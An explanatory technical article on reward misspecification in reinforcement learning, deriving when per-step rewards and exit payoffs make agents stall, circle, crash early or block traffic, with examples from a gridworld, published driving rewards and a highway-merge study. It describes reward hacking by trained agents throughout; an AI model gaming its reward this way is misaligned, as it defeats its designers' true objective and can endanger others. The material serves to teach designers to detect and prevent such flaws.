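# Reward misspecification from time-based incentives in reinforcement learning agents

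## How per-step rewards and the end of an episode combine

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. The designer's reward function scores the outcomes of its actions, and training adjusts the program to make the total score as high as possible. Reward misspecification means that the function rewards something other than what the designer wants. It commonly occurs when the program gains or loses a little reward at every step. The total then depends on how long a run lasts, and training will lengthen or shorten runs to raise it, even where the task calls for the opposite. Designers often create this incentive by accident, through a term for speed, a penalty for each step or a bonus for finishing. A simulated car may linger short of its exit to keep collecting reward, or a robot may crash early because a crash stops the penalties.

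### Basic terms

A robot has to carry a parcel across a simulated warehouse to a loading bay. The robot's control program is the agent. At each time step, it receives the state (the robot's position, the shelves, the other robots) and picks an action, such as a turn or a burst of speed. Its policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. After every action, the agent receives a reward, a single number. An episode ends when the robot reaches the bay, and the simulator then returns it to the start. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

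Most designers weight the rewards in that sum using a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100 instead of infinity.

Suppose now that the designer worries about the robot sitting still early in training, and gives it a per-step reward of 0.3 for every step in which its wheels turn and it hits nothing. The robot also gets a bonus on arrival, called the exit payoff. Together these make up the proxy reward, which the robot is trained on. The true objective is quick delivery. A moving robot ranks above a parked one under both the proxy reward and the true objective, but the two differ on a robot that drives laps around the shelves with the parcel on board. If the laps score well, the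 robot's policy is a case of reward hacking, meaning that it scores high on the proxy reward but fails the true objective.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the term its first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant. Nearly every proxy therefore fails the test, so it is not much help in identifying bad designs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. A robot that circles forever counts as reward hacking under this definition too, because even a crude hand-written route planner delivers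 more parcels.

### The threshold for leaving

Let c be the per-step reward, B the exit payoff and T the number of steps before the exit. The agent collects c at each of T steps and then B, which the discount factor has by that time shrunk T times:

return = c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1) c + γ^T B

Everything before the last term is a geometric series, with the sum c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). Gathering the terms in γ^T gives

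return = c/(1 − γ) + γ^T (B − c/(1 − γ))

The first part, c/(1 − γ), is what the agent would earn by never leaving, and it does not depend on T. The choice of when to leave affects only the second part, where γ^T shrinks as T grows. If B exceeds c/(1 − γ), the bracket is positive, so delay reduces a gain and an earlier ending yields a higher return (an exit incentive). If B is less than c/(1 − γ), the bracket is negative, so delay reduces a loss and a longer episode yields a higher return (a stay incentive).

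For the warehouse robot, with c = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 30. If the shortest route to the bay takes 40 steps, the returns are as follows.

| Steps before the exit | Return with a bonus of 20 | Return with a bonus of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 23.31 | 36.69 |
| 100 | 26.34 | 33.66 |
| 400 | 29.82 | 30.18 |
| never leaves | 30.00 | 30.00 |

A bonus of 20 is 67 times the per-step reward, but it still leaves an incentive to stay out of the bay. At the door, the robot can enter now for 20, or drive one more step for 0.3 and then enter for a discounted bonus of 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. Waiting gives a total of 20.1. The robot faces the same choice at every later step, so the best policy never enters. With a bonus of 40, waiting gives 0.3 + 39.6 = 39.9, so the robot should enter at once.

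Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same threshold for tasks without randomness in which every step gives the same reward. They treat the undiscounted sum of per-step rewards as the real goal and ask when the discounted return ranks policies in the same order. With c positive, the two rankings agree if the exit payoff is below c/(1 − γ) and are reversed if it is above. The designer of a balancing task, where the goal is to stay up, wants the rankings to agree, while the designer of the warehouse robot needs them reversed.

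The threshold also depends on γ, which designers tend to choose for other reasons. A value close to 1 makes training slower and less stable, as Yin and colleagues note, and a low value makes the agent short-sighted. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995, a small change by the field's standards, doubles the threshold to 60, so the bonus of 40 that had stopped the robot from delaying is no longer enough. At γ = 0.999, the threshold is 300.

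### Episodes without discounting

Some designers leave out the discount factor and cap the episode at H steps instead. Leaving after T steps then yields cT + B and never leaving yields cH, so leaving wins when B exceeds c(H − T). In words, the bonus has to outweigh the per-step rewards that the agent gives up. With H = 1,000 and an exit after 40 steps, that means 0.3 × 960 = 288. (With both a cap and a discount factor, the bar is c(1 − γ^(H−T))/(1 − γ), which turns into c(H − T) as γ approaches 1 and into c/(1 − γ) as H grows without limit.)

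A bonus of 300 satisfies the inequality, since a prompt delivery earns 312 and staying out earns 300. But the inequality compares only one exit time with never exiting, and the robot can choose other exit times. For any positive c, cT + B increases with T, whatever B is. A robot that drives laps for 999 steps and then rolls into the bay earns 599.7. The bonus therefore leads the robot to deliver at the last possible moment, and a larger bonus would not make it deliver sooner.

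Without discounting, only a change to c removes the incentive to stay. Setting c to zero removes it, but every exit time then earns B, so the agent has no reason to prefer the short route to the long one. The usual remedy is a step cost, a negative per-step reward, so that each further step lowers the return. A discount factor below 1 also works when c = 0, because the return is then γ^T B, which falls as T grows.

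A cap on episode length can cause either termination or truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, written for its library of training environments, uses "termination" for an ending that belongs to the task, such as success, a fall, or a deadline that is part of the problem. The agent can receive no more reward after termination. Truncation occurs when a time limit on training ends an episode although the task would have continued. Learning code that mistakes truncation for termination gives the agent wrong estimates of the value of later states.

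### Adding a constant to every reward

The sign of c depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale, and that choice can change which policy is best only if the task ends. In a task that never ends, adding a constant k to every reward raises every policy's return by k/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. In a task that ends after T steps, the same change raises the return by k(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which depends on T and therefore favours some policies over others.

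Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in a maze. Suppose an agent receives −1 per step until it escapes, with no discounting and a cap of 1,000 steps. Escaping in 20 steps earns −20, and wandering until the cap earns −1,000. Adding 2 to every reward changes these totals to 20 and 1,000, so the best policy is now to avoid the exit. The moves within the maze are still equally good relative to each other, but each step spent there now earns +1 instead of −1.

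An agent that stops receiving rewards is mathematically in the same position as one that receives a reward of 0 for ever. This 0 is implicit, so it does not change when the designer shifts the other rewards. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show this for an idealised agent that knows the probabilities of its environment exactly. They prove that such an agent avoids a guaranteed end if rewards cannot be negative, and seeks one if they are all negative. In terms of the threshold rule, B is 0 by default, which is below c/(1 − γ) when c is positive and above it when c is negative.

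The shift can also come from the learning algorithm. Reward centering, which speeds up learning in tasks without end, subtracts the average reward from every reward. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, point out that in a task with an ending, subtracting a large enough constant makes it optimal to finish as fast as possible. To correct this, they treat the ending as Martin and colleagues do, as an endless loop that gives a reward of 0, and shift the rewards in the loop as well. The algorithm then subtracts b from every ordinary reward and b/(1 − γ) on the step that ends the episode. Every return falls by b/(1 − γ), whatever its T, so the threshold and the exit payoff fall by the same amount and the gap between them doesn't change. The correction is a special case of potential-based shaping, which adds to each reward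 the discounted change in a score assigned to each state.

A constant per-step reward can change the best policy only if the agent can affect the episode's length, T, so it is harmless when every episode has the same length. When the agent can affect the length, the reward's sign alone can determine the best policy. *DERAIL* (2020) illustrates this with two tests in which the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state, which ends the episode at once. The per-step reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so the best policy in the first is the worst in the second. The documentation of `imitation`, a software library for learning from demonstrations and feedback, warns that a reward-learning method can solve the familiar benchmarks CartPole (keep a pole upright on a cart) or MountainCar (get a car to the top of a hill) by learning only the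 sign of the reward.

Designers also choose the sign of the per-step reward deliberately. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training locomotion controllers from human motion, a constant positive survival reward at each step discourages early endings. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), which fits reward functions to preferences, instead forces all rewards to be negative for a landing task, where an ending generally means success. The sign had to be chosen by hand because adding a constant to the reward function doesn't change how well it fits the preferences.

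### Rewards that vary from step to step

In practice there is seldom a single c, since rewards depend on what the agent does. The threshold then becomes a bound that has to hold in the worst case. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive one for a designer who wants to make a crash unattractive. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a crash costs C at every step for ever after, which amounts to an exit payoff of −C/(1 − γ). There is also a point of no return, at most H* steps before the crash. A safe action guarantees at least r_min per step, while an unsafe one might collect r_max for H* steps before the penalty begins. Safe actions therefore come out ahead in every state if

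C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^(H*) − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, the exit payoff has to be below about −10.6. If r_min and r_max both equal c, the condition reduces to the threshold rule, B < c/(1 − γ). When rewards can vary, the condition is stricter because we don't know which rewards the agent will find.

The bound assumes a deterministic environment. For stochastic tasks, *ROSARL* (2023) gives a strict upper limit on the reward for unsafe terminal states, above which optimal policies no longer minimise the probability of ending there. Its experiments on a small chain of states suggest that the required penalty depends heavily on how much control the agent has over its next state.

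When rewards vary, raising γ towards 1 can also fail to remove the effect of discounting on which policy is best. Yin and colleagues give an example with two states and an exit. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1. From the second, the agent can leave for a reward of −1 or go back to the first for a reward of γ. Each round trip loses 1 − γ, so the undiscounted loss from cycling forever grows without limit. The discounted return from cycling is only −1, however, because each reward of γ cancels the next −1 after discounting. Leaving gives −1 − γ, so cycling has the higher discounted return for every γ below 1. An exit reward of 2/γ fixes this by raising the discounted return for leaving to −1 + γ.

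### Which failures to expect

When the per-step reward c is positive and the exit payoff is below c/(1 − γ), the agent gains by stalling or circling, and an agent that shares a road or corridor may also gain by blocking it. Under discounting, a payoff above this threshold removes the incentive to delay, but the agent receives it for any behavior that triggers it, including behavior the designer may not have intended.

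A negative c makes the agent hurry, but it can also make the agent prefer an ending that fails the task. If the warehouse robot receives a reward of −0.3 per step, with γ = 0.99, staying out forever gives a discounted total of −30. A robot that has not yet found the bay then does better to crash for a penalty of 20 than to stay out. Raising the crash penalty to 40 makes crashing worse than staying out, but it can also make standing still better than trying to reach the bay. If a dash for the bay earns no reward on success and ends in a crash more than three times in four, the robot does better to stay where it is and take the step penalty indefinitely.

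## Step costs that make a bad exit attractive

In a task with a good exit and a bad one, the bad exit has a lower payoff but may take many fewer steps to reach. If it saves enough steps, or if the step cost is high enough, the bad exit yields the higher return.

### The 4×3 gridworld

The standard illustration comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high. One square is a wall. Two squares on the right-hand edge end the episode, one with a reward of +1 and the other with a reward of −1.

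| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 3 | | | | +1 |
| Row 2 | | wall | | −1 |
| Row 1 | start | | | |

The agent can move up, down, left or right, but the floor is slippery. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent hits the wall or the edge, it stays where it is. Rewards are not discounted. The agent receives the same reward r for each step it takes to reach an exit. In the basic version r is −0.04, so an agent that reaches the +1 exit after ten steps has a return of 0.6.

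Two five-move routes lead from the start to the +1 exit. One goes up the left side and along the top. The other goes along the bottom and up the third column, where a sideways slip can drop the agent into the −1 exit. The −1 exit is only four moves from the start.

Russell and Norvig give the best policy for several ranges of r. Gao (2021) draws most of the same policies square by square in *Lecture 18 Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*. Squares appear below as (column, row).

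| Per-step reward r | Best policy |
| --- | --- |
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even the −1 exit. From the start, it goes right along the bottom row and then up into −1. |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest way to +1 and accepts the risk of falling into −1. From (3,1), it goes up past the −1 exit. |
| −0.04 | Takes the long way round from (3,1), back along the bottom row and up the left side. |
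| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk at all. Next to the −1 exit, it pushes against walls until a slip carries it to safety. |
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits. |

Six more policies are optimal for other values of r.

The first row follows from a short calculation. Without slips, taking the −1 exit from the start would save the agent one step and give up 2 in payoff, so the agent would do better by taking it once the step cost exceeded 2. Slips lower that threshold because a move works only four times in five. A path one step shorter therefore saves about 1.25 moves on average, and 2/1.25 is 1.6, close to the figure in the table.

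For an agent that has slipped into the bottom right corner, directly below the −1 exit, the bad exit becomes the better choice at a much lower step cost. The agent's choice is between moving up, into the exit, and moving left, to start back toward +1. Each move reaches its own target with probability 0.8 and the other's target with probability 0.1, so moving up is better once the expected return from the square on the left falls below −1. Solving for the values of the squares shows that this happens at a step cost of about 0.45.

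When r is positive, the agent gains by staying forever, so it only has to avoid leaving by accident. In the three squares that border an exit, it moves directly away from that exit, and in all the others every move is equally good. By the threshold rule, discounting changes this for very small rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.005 per step forever is worth 0.5, which is less than the +1 exit.

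The fourth row shows that a very small step cost has a distortion of its own. In the bottom right corner, the only move without risk is down, into the edge of the board. Nine times in ten the agent stays where it is, and one time in ten it slips left to safety, so getting out takes ten steps on average. Moving left takes only 1.1 steps on average, but it ends in the −1 exit one time in nine. Pushing against the edge therefore wastes about 8.9 steps to avoid a one-in-nine chance of losing 1 + V, where V is the expected return from the square on the left. The two moves are equally good when

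step cost = (1 + V)/80

At that point V is about 0.77, which gives a step cost of 0.022 and matches the boundary in the table. Below that step cost, the agent does better by spending ten steps against a wall, because the added safety outweighs the total penalty for those steps.

A deadline can make an agent hurry even without a step cost. If an agent in (3,1) has three steps left, it has to go straight up past the −1 exit to have any chance of reaching +1. With 100 steps left, it can take the safe route.

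### Choosing between two exits

The same comparison works for any task with two exits. Let the step cost be s, so that the per-step reward is −s. The good exit pays G after T_G steps, and the bad exit pays B after T_B steps. Without discounting, the returns are G − sT_G and B − sT_B, and the bad exit wins when

s(T_G − T_B) > G − B

In words, the step cost times the steps saved has to exceed the difference in payoffs.

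Suppose the good exit gives a reward of +10 and takes 150 steps to reach, while the bad exit gives −1 and takes 20. At a step cost of 0.1, the good exit returns 10 − 15 = −5 and the bad exit returns −1 − 2 = −3. The agent takes the bad exit, although its reward is 11 points lower, because taking 130 fewer steps saves 13 points. The good exit has the higher return only if the step cost is below 11/130, or about 0.085.

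A step cost of 0.1 looks negligible beside a payoff of 10, so designers can easily miss the problem if they compare the payoff with the cost of a single step instead of the cost of the whole trip.

Discounting makes the bad exit even more attractive, because it shrinks the distant reward more than the near one. With γ = 0.99, the returns in the example become −5.57 for the good exit and −2.64 for the bad one, and the good exit has the higher return only if the step cost is below about 0.051. A designer who chose a step cost of 0.07 based on the undiscounted totals would therefore still get an agent that takes the bad exit.

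The number of steps to the good exit also depends on how well the agent has learned the task. At a step cost of 0.1, the good exit gives a higher return than the bad one if the agent can reach it in fewer than 130 steps. A skilled agent that needs 60 steps would earn 4. An agent that still needs 150 steps earns more by taking the bad exit. Once it has learned to do that, it gets little further practice on the longer route, which can keep it from learning the best policy even when that policy takes the good exit.

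In *MDP*, Hahsler simulated the gridworld with the basic step cost of 0.04, using a policy whose moves he had drawn at random. In 1,000 episodes it never reached either exit within the limit of 100 steps, so it earned −4 each time. The best policy averaged about 0.74. A policy that walked straight into the −1 exit would earn roughly −1.2, which is far worse than the best policy but much better than the random one. An agent that learns by trial and error and hasn't yet found the +1 exit would therefore have good reason to take the −1 exit.

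### Crashing, idling and arriving under published driving rewards

In most driving simulations a collision ends the episode, so it is a bad exit. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined whether published reward functions make collisions attractive. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and chose ten for close study. They had to write to the researchers about most of these ten, because the publications left out parts of the reward function or the conditions that end an episode.

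They then estimated the return for three simple drives, in which the car arrives safely, stays parked, or drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. People would ordinarily rank them in that order. One of the ten rewards was for a task in which collisions appear to be impossible. Under seven of the other nine, the crash has a higher return than staying parked.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
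| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town, with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Town, with a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town, CARLA simulator's own benchmark | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, trained partly by imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
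| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For the crowd task, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71. The penalty as they define it, 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) at a speed v of 1.35 metres per second, gives about −2,342 instead, and only this value leads to the risk figure that they report for the task.)

Step costs cause only some of these failures. In the lower five rows, the main cause is a positive reward for speed or distance. Half a drive earns hundreds or thousands of points, and a crash deducts only a few. The CARLA benchmark reward gives 1 point per metre and deducts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, plus 2 points if the car ends up fully in the wrong lane. The racing reward has no crash penalty, but its task is a video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

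The roundabout reward is different, because its step cost would make crashing score better than staying parked even without the reward for speed. The car loses 0.1 points for every tenth of a second, 10 points for a collision and 1 point for leaving its lane. If it stays parked until the 50-second time limit, it loses 50 points. If it crashes after 12.5 seconds, it loses 12.5 points in step costs and 11 for colliding and leaving its lane, a total of 23.5, and if it crashes immediately, it loses only the 11 points.

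This result depends on how often the simulator applies the step cost. In the roundabout task, the agent chooses an action every 0.4 seconds, but the simulator adds up the reward in steps of 0.1 seconds. If it subtracted the same 0.1 points once per decision instead, staying parked would lose 12.5 points and crashing halfway about 14 (leaving the speed reward aside), so crashing would correctly be the worse outcome.

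In the town task with a motion planner, the car loses 50 points for running out of time, the same as for a collision. A car that stays parked until time runs out also loses almost 17 points per second for failing to match its desired speed, so it receives the same penalty as a crash on top of several minutes of speed penalties.

These returns are estimates. Knox and colleagues assume near-perfect driving before the crash, and a 1 km trip where they could not find the length. For most of the seven rewards, the gap between crashing and staying parked is hundreds of points or more, so different assumptions would be unlikely to reverse the order. Knox and colleagues also leave out discounting because, they argue, in tasks that end it usually helps the learning algorithm and isn't part of the goal. Nearly all of the original papers used discounting in training.

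### How much crash risk a reward tolerates

The intersection and crowd rewards rank the three drives correctly. But an agent rarely chooses between a certain crash and a certain arrival. It chooses whether to set out on a trip that might end either way, and the correct order doesn't settle how much risk it should accept. To measure this, Knox and colleagues borrow the indifference point from utility theory. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, and let G stand for the return. The indifference point is the value of p at which setting out and staying parked have the same expected return:

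G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

If the agent's chance of success is higher than this, it does better to drive.

The intersection reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 is the clearest example because it has only three parts: −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a turn of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps.

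- A successful turn returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- Waiting until the time limit of 20 seconds takes 100 steps and returns −1.

Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, so the agent does better to drive than to wait even if it crashes on nearly one attempt in six.

To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

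km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half trip before the crash. The result is 0.11 km for the intersection reward and 1.02 km for the crowd reward, which has a higher indifference point of 0.96. The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, yet the authors estimate that it would favour driving by a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The estimate is rough because they obtained it by multiplying the crash rate of sober drivers of that age by 37, but even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.

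The time limit also affects how much risk the agent tolerates, because it determines the total penalty for waiting. Isele and colleagues used a limit of 60 seconds for intersections with a blocked view. If the turn itself takes as long as before, waiting now returns −3 instead of −1, and the indifference point drops to 0.65. The agent should then drive even if it crashes on one attempt in three, although the crash penalty hasn't changed and a blocked view is a reason for more caution. Without a limit, a car that waited for 200 seconds would lose as much reward as in an immediate collision.

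Discounting matters less here. With the per-step discount factor of 0.99 that Isele and colleagues used in training, the indifference point for the 20-second version is 0.87, so the tolerated crash risk falls from 16.5% to 13%.

### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues turned these comparisons into a list of eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function, mostly before training. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

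| Check | Sign of trouble | Result or example from driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, without a guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Order of preference | A drive that people clearly prefer gets a lower return | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more risk than people would accept | All 9 rewards |
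| Learnable loopholes | A trained agent shows an unwanted habit that raises its return | A racing car that always keeps to the centre of the track |
| Missing outcomes | The reward omits something that matters | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | A collision penalty and a charge for repairs |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
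| Incomplete description | A paper omits the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or step duration | 9 of 10 papers |

A step cost can pass the first check, for shaping, and still fail the next two. Knox and colleagues are confident that neither the intersection reward nor the crowd reward contains shaping, although both penalize every step. Passengers care about time spent on the road, so the penalty measures a real outcome. Only a comparison of whole drives shows whether the penalty is too large relative to the rest of the reward.

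The last check matters for step costs because their effect depends on details outside the reward function that papers often omit. In the roundabout example, the step duration determines whether the step cost alone makes crashing better than waiting. In the intersection example, the time limit changes the crash risk the agent tolerates from one in six to one in three.

Trial-and-error design is a likely source of low crash penalties, though the paper doesn't trace any particular penalty to it. A designer who sees that the agent refuses to move can lower the penalty until it starts driving, and the agent's behaviour in the simulator then appears to confirm the new value. Knox and colleagues object that a reward tuned this way suits the algorithm and training length the designer used, and may fail in other settings. They accept trial and error when the designer adjusts a separate shaping reward,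 or when the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's view of what the task should reward.

### What the obvious repairs distort

Lowering the step cost restores the good exit in the two-exit example, but it does much less to reduce crash risk. If Isele and colleagues had set the step cost to zero, arriving would return 1, waiting 0 and crashing −10. The agent would be indifferent between driving and waiting at a 10/11 chance of arriving safely, so it would still do better to drive at crash risks of up to 9%. Most of this tolerance comes from the ratio of the crash penalty to the reward for arriving. Without a step cost or discounting, the agent would also have no reason to use the first safe gap in traffic.

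Another option is to increase the reward for success. In the two-exit example, raising the good exit's reward from 10 to 13 changes its return from −5 to −2, which beats the bad exit's −3. At the intersection, however, a larger reward makes the agent more reckless. If getting across earns 10 instead of 1, a successful turn returns 9.8 and the indifference point falls to a 0.46 probability of success, so driving would have the higher expected return even if slightly more than half of all attempts ended in a crash.

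That leaves the crash penalty, P. For the intersection reward with the 20-second limit, driving beats waiting if the risk of a crash is below 1.8/(P + 0.9).

| Crash penalty | Highest crash risk at which driving beats waiting |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 16.5% |
| 100 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.18% |
| 180,000 | 0.001% |

The last row corresponds to about 2,000 km per collision, roughly what Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk teenage driver. Even this low standard requires a penalty 180,000 times as large as the reward for arriving, because each trip covers only 20 metres.

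An untrained agent cannot learn to drive under a penalty high enough for a real road, at least not by starting from random actions. If it crashes on half its attempts, the published penalty of 10 gives it an expected return of −4.65 for driving, against −1 for waiting, so it already does better not to move. No fixed penalty solves both problems, because the published value is far too low for a real road but high enough to discourage an untrained agent from practising.

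Over-caution can also persist in an agent that has learned the task perfectly. Suppose the designer of the gridworld changes the −1 exit to −10. The agent in the bottom right corner then pushes against the edge at any step cost below about 0.12, up from 0.022. It therefore does so at the textbook's basic step cost of 0.04, where it would previously have moved left. Further training will not change this policy because it is optimal for the new reward.

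Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a realistic crash penalty would leave the agent at a standstill. They reply that the reward function should describe the task, which doesn't change as the agent improves. The designer can help an inexperienced agent in other ways, such as starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low crash penalty and raising it in stages to its true value as the agent improves. The low penalty is temporary shaping and doesn't affect which policy is best once the penalty reaches its final level.

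The table suggests that, under such a schedule, the designer could raise the penalty at the intersection from 10 to 100 only after the agent's crash risk had fallen below 1.8%, since otherwise waiting would become the better choice. Knox and colleagues did not test this, and they leave to future work the task of showing that agents can learn from rewards that pass their first three checks. The reply to the objection is therefore plausible but supported only by argument.

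They also suggest choosing the final values by expressing every part of the reward in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued each death that a safety measure prevents at $11.6 million in 2020. A step cost would then be the price of the passengers' time, and the crash penalty would be the expected cost of injuries and damage. The designer would have a reason for the ratio between the two that doesn't depend on how a particular agent behaved in training, although many other effects of driving, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, are hard to price.

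## Vehicles that gain by staying on the road

Open networks are simulated road networks that vehicles enter and leave during an episode. An autonomous vehicle in such a network collects rewards only until it leaves, so a positive per-step reward with no reward for exiting gives it an incentive to stay. If the reward depends on how fast other cars are moving, the vehicle can earn a good deal while standing still in traffic, though it would earn nothing parked on an empty road. On a single-lane road, a vehicle that acts on the incentive to stay holds up everyone behind it.

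Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on traffic in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* by training autonomous vehicles with nine versions of one reward function. The number of vehicles exiting the road per hour was 271 under the worst version and 1,797 under the best, compared with 1,558 when simulated human drivers controlled every vehicle.

### The merge

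The simulated main road is 700 metres long, and a ramp joins it after 600 metres. The target inflow is 2,000 vehicles per hour on the main road and 200 on the ramp. One in ten vehicles on the main road is autonomous. The others follow a standard model of human driving, in which each driver aims for the highest speed that leaves a gap of at least one second to the car in front.

When a car merges at this junction, the human driver behind it brakes, the next one brakes harder, and a stop-and-go wave travels back up the road. An autonomous vehicle can prevent the wave by slowing down gently before the junction to leave a gap for the merging car. The true objective is a high outflow, the number of vehicles leaving the network per hour, and a vehicle may have to drive a little slower to achieve it.

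All the autonomous vehicles run the same policy, but each one acts only on what its own sensors could detect, such as the speed of the car ahead and the distance to the next merging car. An episode lasts 2,000 half-second steps, or about 17 minutes. Each vehicle receives its own rewards, which stop when it leaves the road.

Cui and colleagues had used outflow as the reward for a central controller, but they rejected it for separately controlled vehicles. A vehicle's driving affects outflow only after the vehicle has left, when it can no longer receive the reward. They therefore needed a reward that a vehicle could collect on the road and that would still make it leave.

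### Why a reward for speed does not reward hurrying

Speed seems the natural candidate. Suppose each vehicle receives its own speed as its per-step reward. In a step of half a second, a vehicle moving at v metres per second covers 0.5v metres. Over the whole trip these distances add up to the length of the route:

0.5 × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) = 700

Without discounting, a vehicle rewarded at each one-second step for its own speed in metres per second collects 1,400 points on a 1,400-metre route, however fast it drives. At 28 metres per second it collects 28 points on each of 50 steps, and at 7 metres per second it collects 7 points on each of 200. Stopping for a minute doesn't change the total, because it adds only zeros. The total depends only on the distance covered, which is the same for every vehicle that finishes the route.

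Discounting changes this only slightly. Cui and colleagues trained with γ = 0.998 and divided speeds by the speed limit. They do not state the limit, but Flow, the software they used to connect the traffic simulator to the learning algorithm, defaults to 30 metres per second for merges of this type. With that limit, the undiscounted return is 1,400/30, or about 46.7. The discounted return is 44.6 at a steady 30 metres per second and 42.6 at 15, so a vehicle that takes twice as long loses less than 5% of its return.

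Cui and colleagues used a reward that depends on the average speed of all vehicles in the network, including those driven by humans. This gives each vehicle some incentive to help the others, but it also weakens the link between a vehicle's reward and its own movement. Suppose 20 vehicles are on the road and 19 of them are moving at 15 metres per second. If the twentieth stands still, the average is 14.25 metres per second, so it still receives 95% of the reward it would get for keeping up. After 100 steps at a standstill, its total reward is 47.5, slightly more than it would receive for the entire trip if the reward were based on its own speed.

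### Time penalty, average speed and exit bonus

The final reward has three parts. While a vehicle is on the road, it receives at each step

−η₁ + η₂ × (average speed / speed limit)

and on the step in which it leaves, it receives a bonus instead. The weights η₁ and η₂ add up to 1. The first is a step cost, which Cui and colleagues call the selfish part of the reward because it depends only on the vehicle's own travel time. The second, which they call collaborative, is the weight on the average speed.

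The sign of the per-step reward depends on the weights. The speed ratio cannot exceed 1, so the reward is never positive if η₂ is 0.5 or less. If η₂ were 0.6, the reward would be positive whenever average speed was above two-thirds of the limit, and vehicles would then gain by staying in the traffic conditions the designer wants. Cui and colleagues tested no weight between 0.5 and 1.

| Time penalty η₁ | Average speed η₂ | Exit bonus | Outflow (vehicles per hour) | Inflow (vehicles per hour) | Average speed (m/s) |
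| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers only | | | 1,558 | 1,725 | 7.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,750 | 1,808 | 16.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 1,772 | 1,832 | 15.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1,622 | 1,685 | 13.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 1,791 | 1,851 | 15.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,797 | 1,857 | 16.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 | 1,741 | 1,802 | 15.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 1,750 | 1,810 | 15.59 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1,745 | 1,808 | 13.11 |
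| 0 | 1 | 0 | 271 | 567 | 1.54 |

With the speed term alone, outflow falls to 17% of the human level. Average speed also falls, to about a fifth of the human level, even though it is the only thing the reward measures. Replacing the speed term with a time penalty raises outflow to 12% above the human level, as does keeping it and adding a bonus of 20.

Cui and colleagues observed that under the policy trained on speed alone, an autonomous vehicle stops and lets the merging vehicles pass at full speed. The stopped vehicle is still rewarded for their speed. It stops before the junction, so it blocks only the main road. Because the road has a single lane, stopping after the junction would also block the ramp traffic and reduce the average speed to zero.

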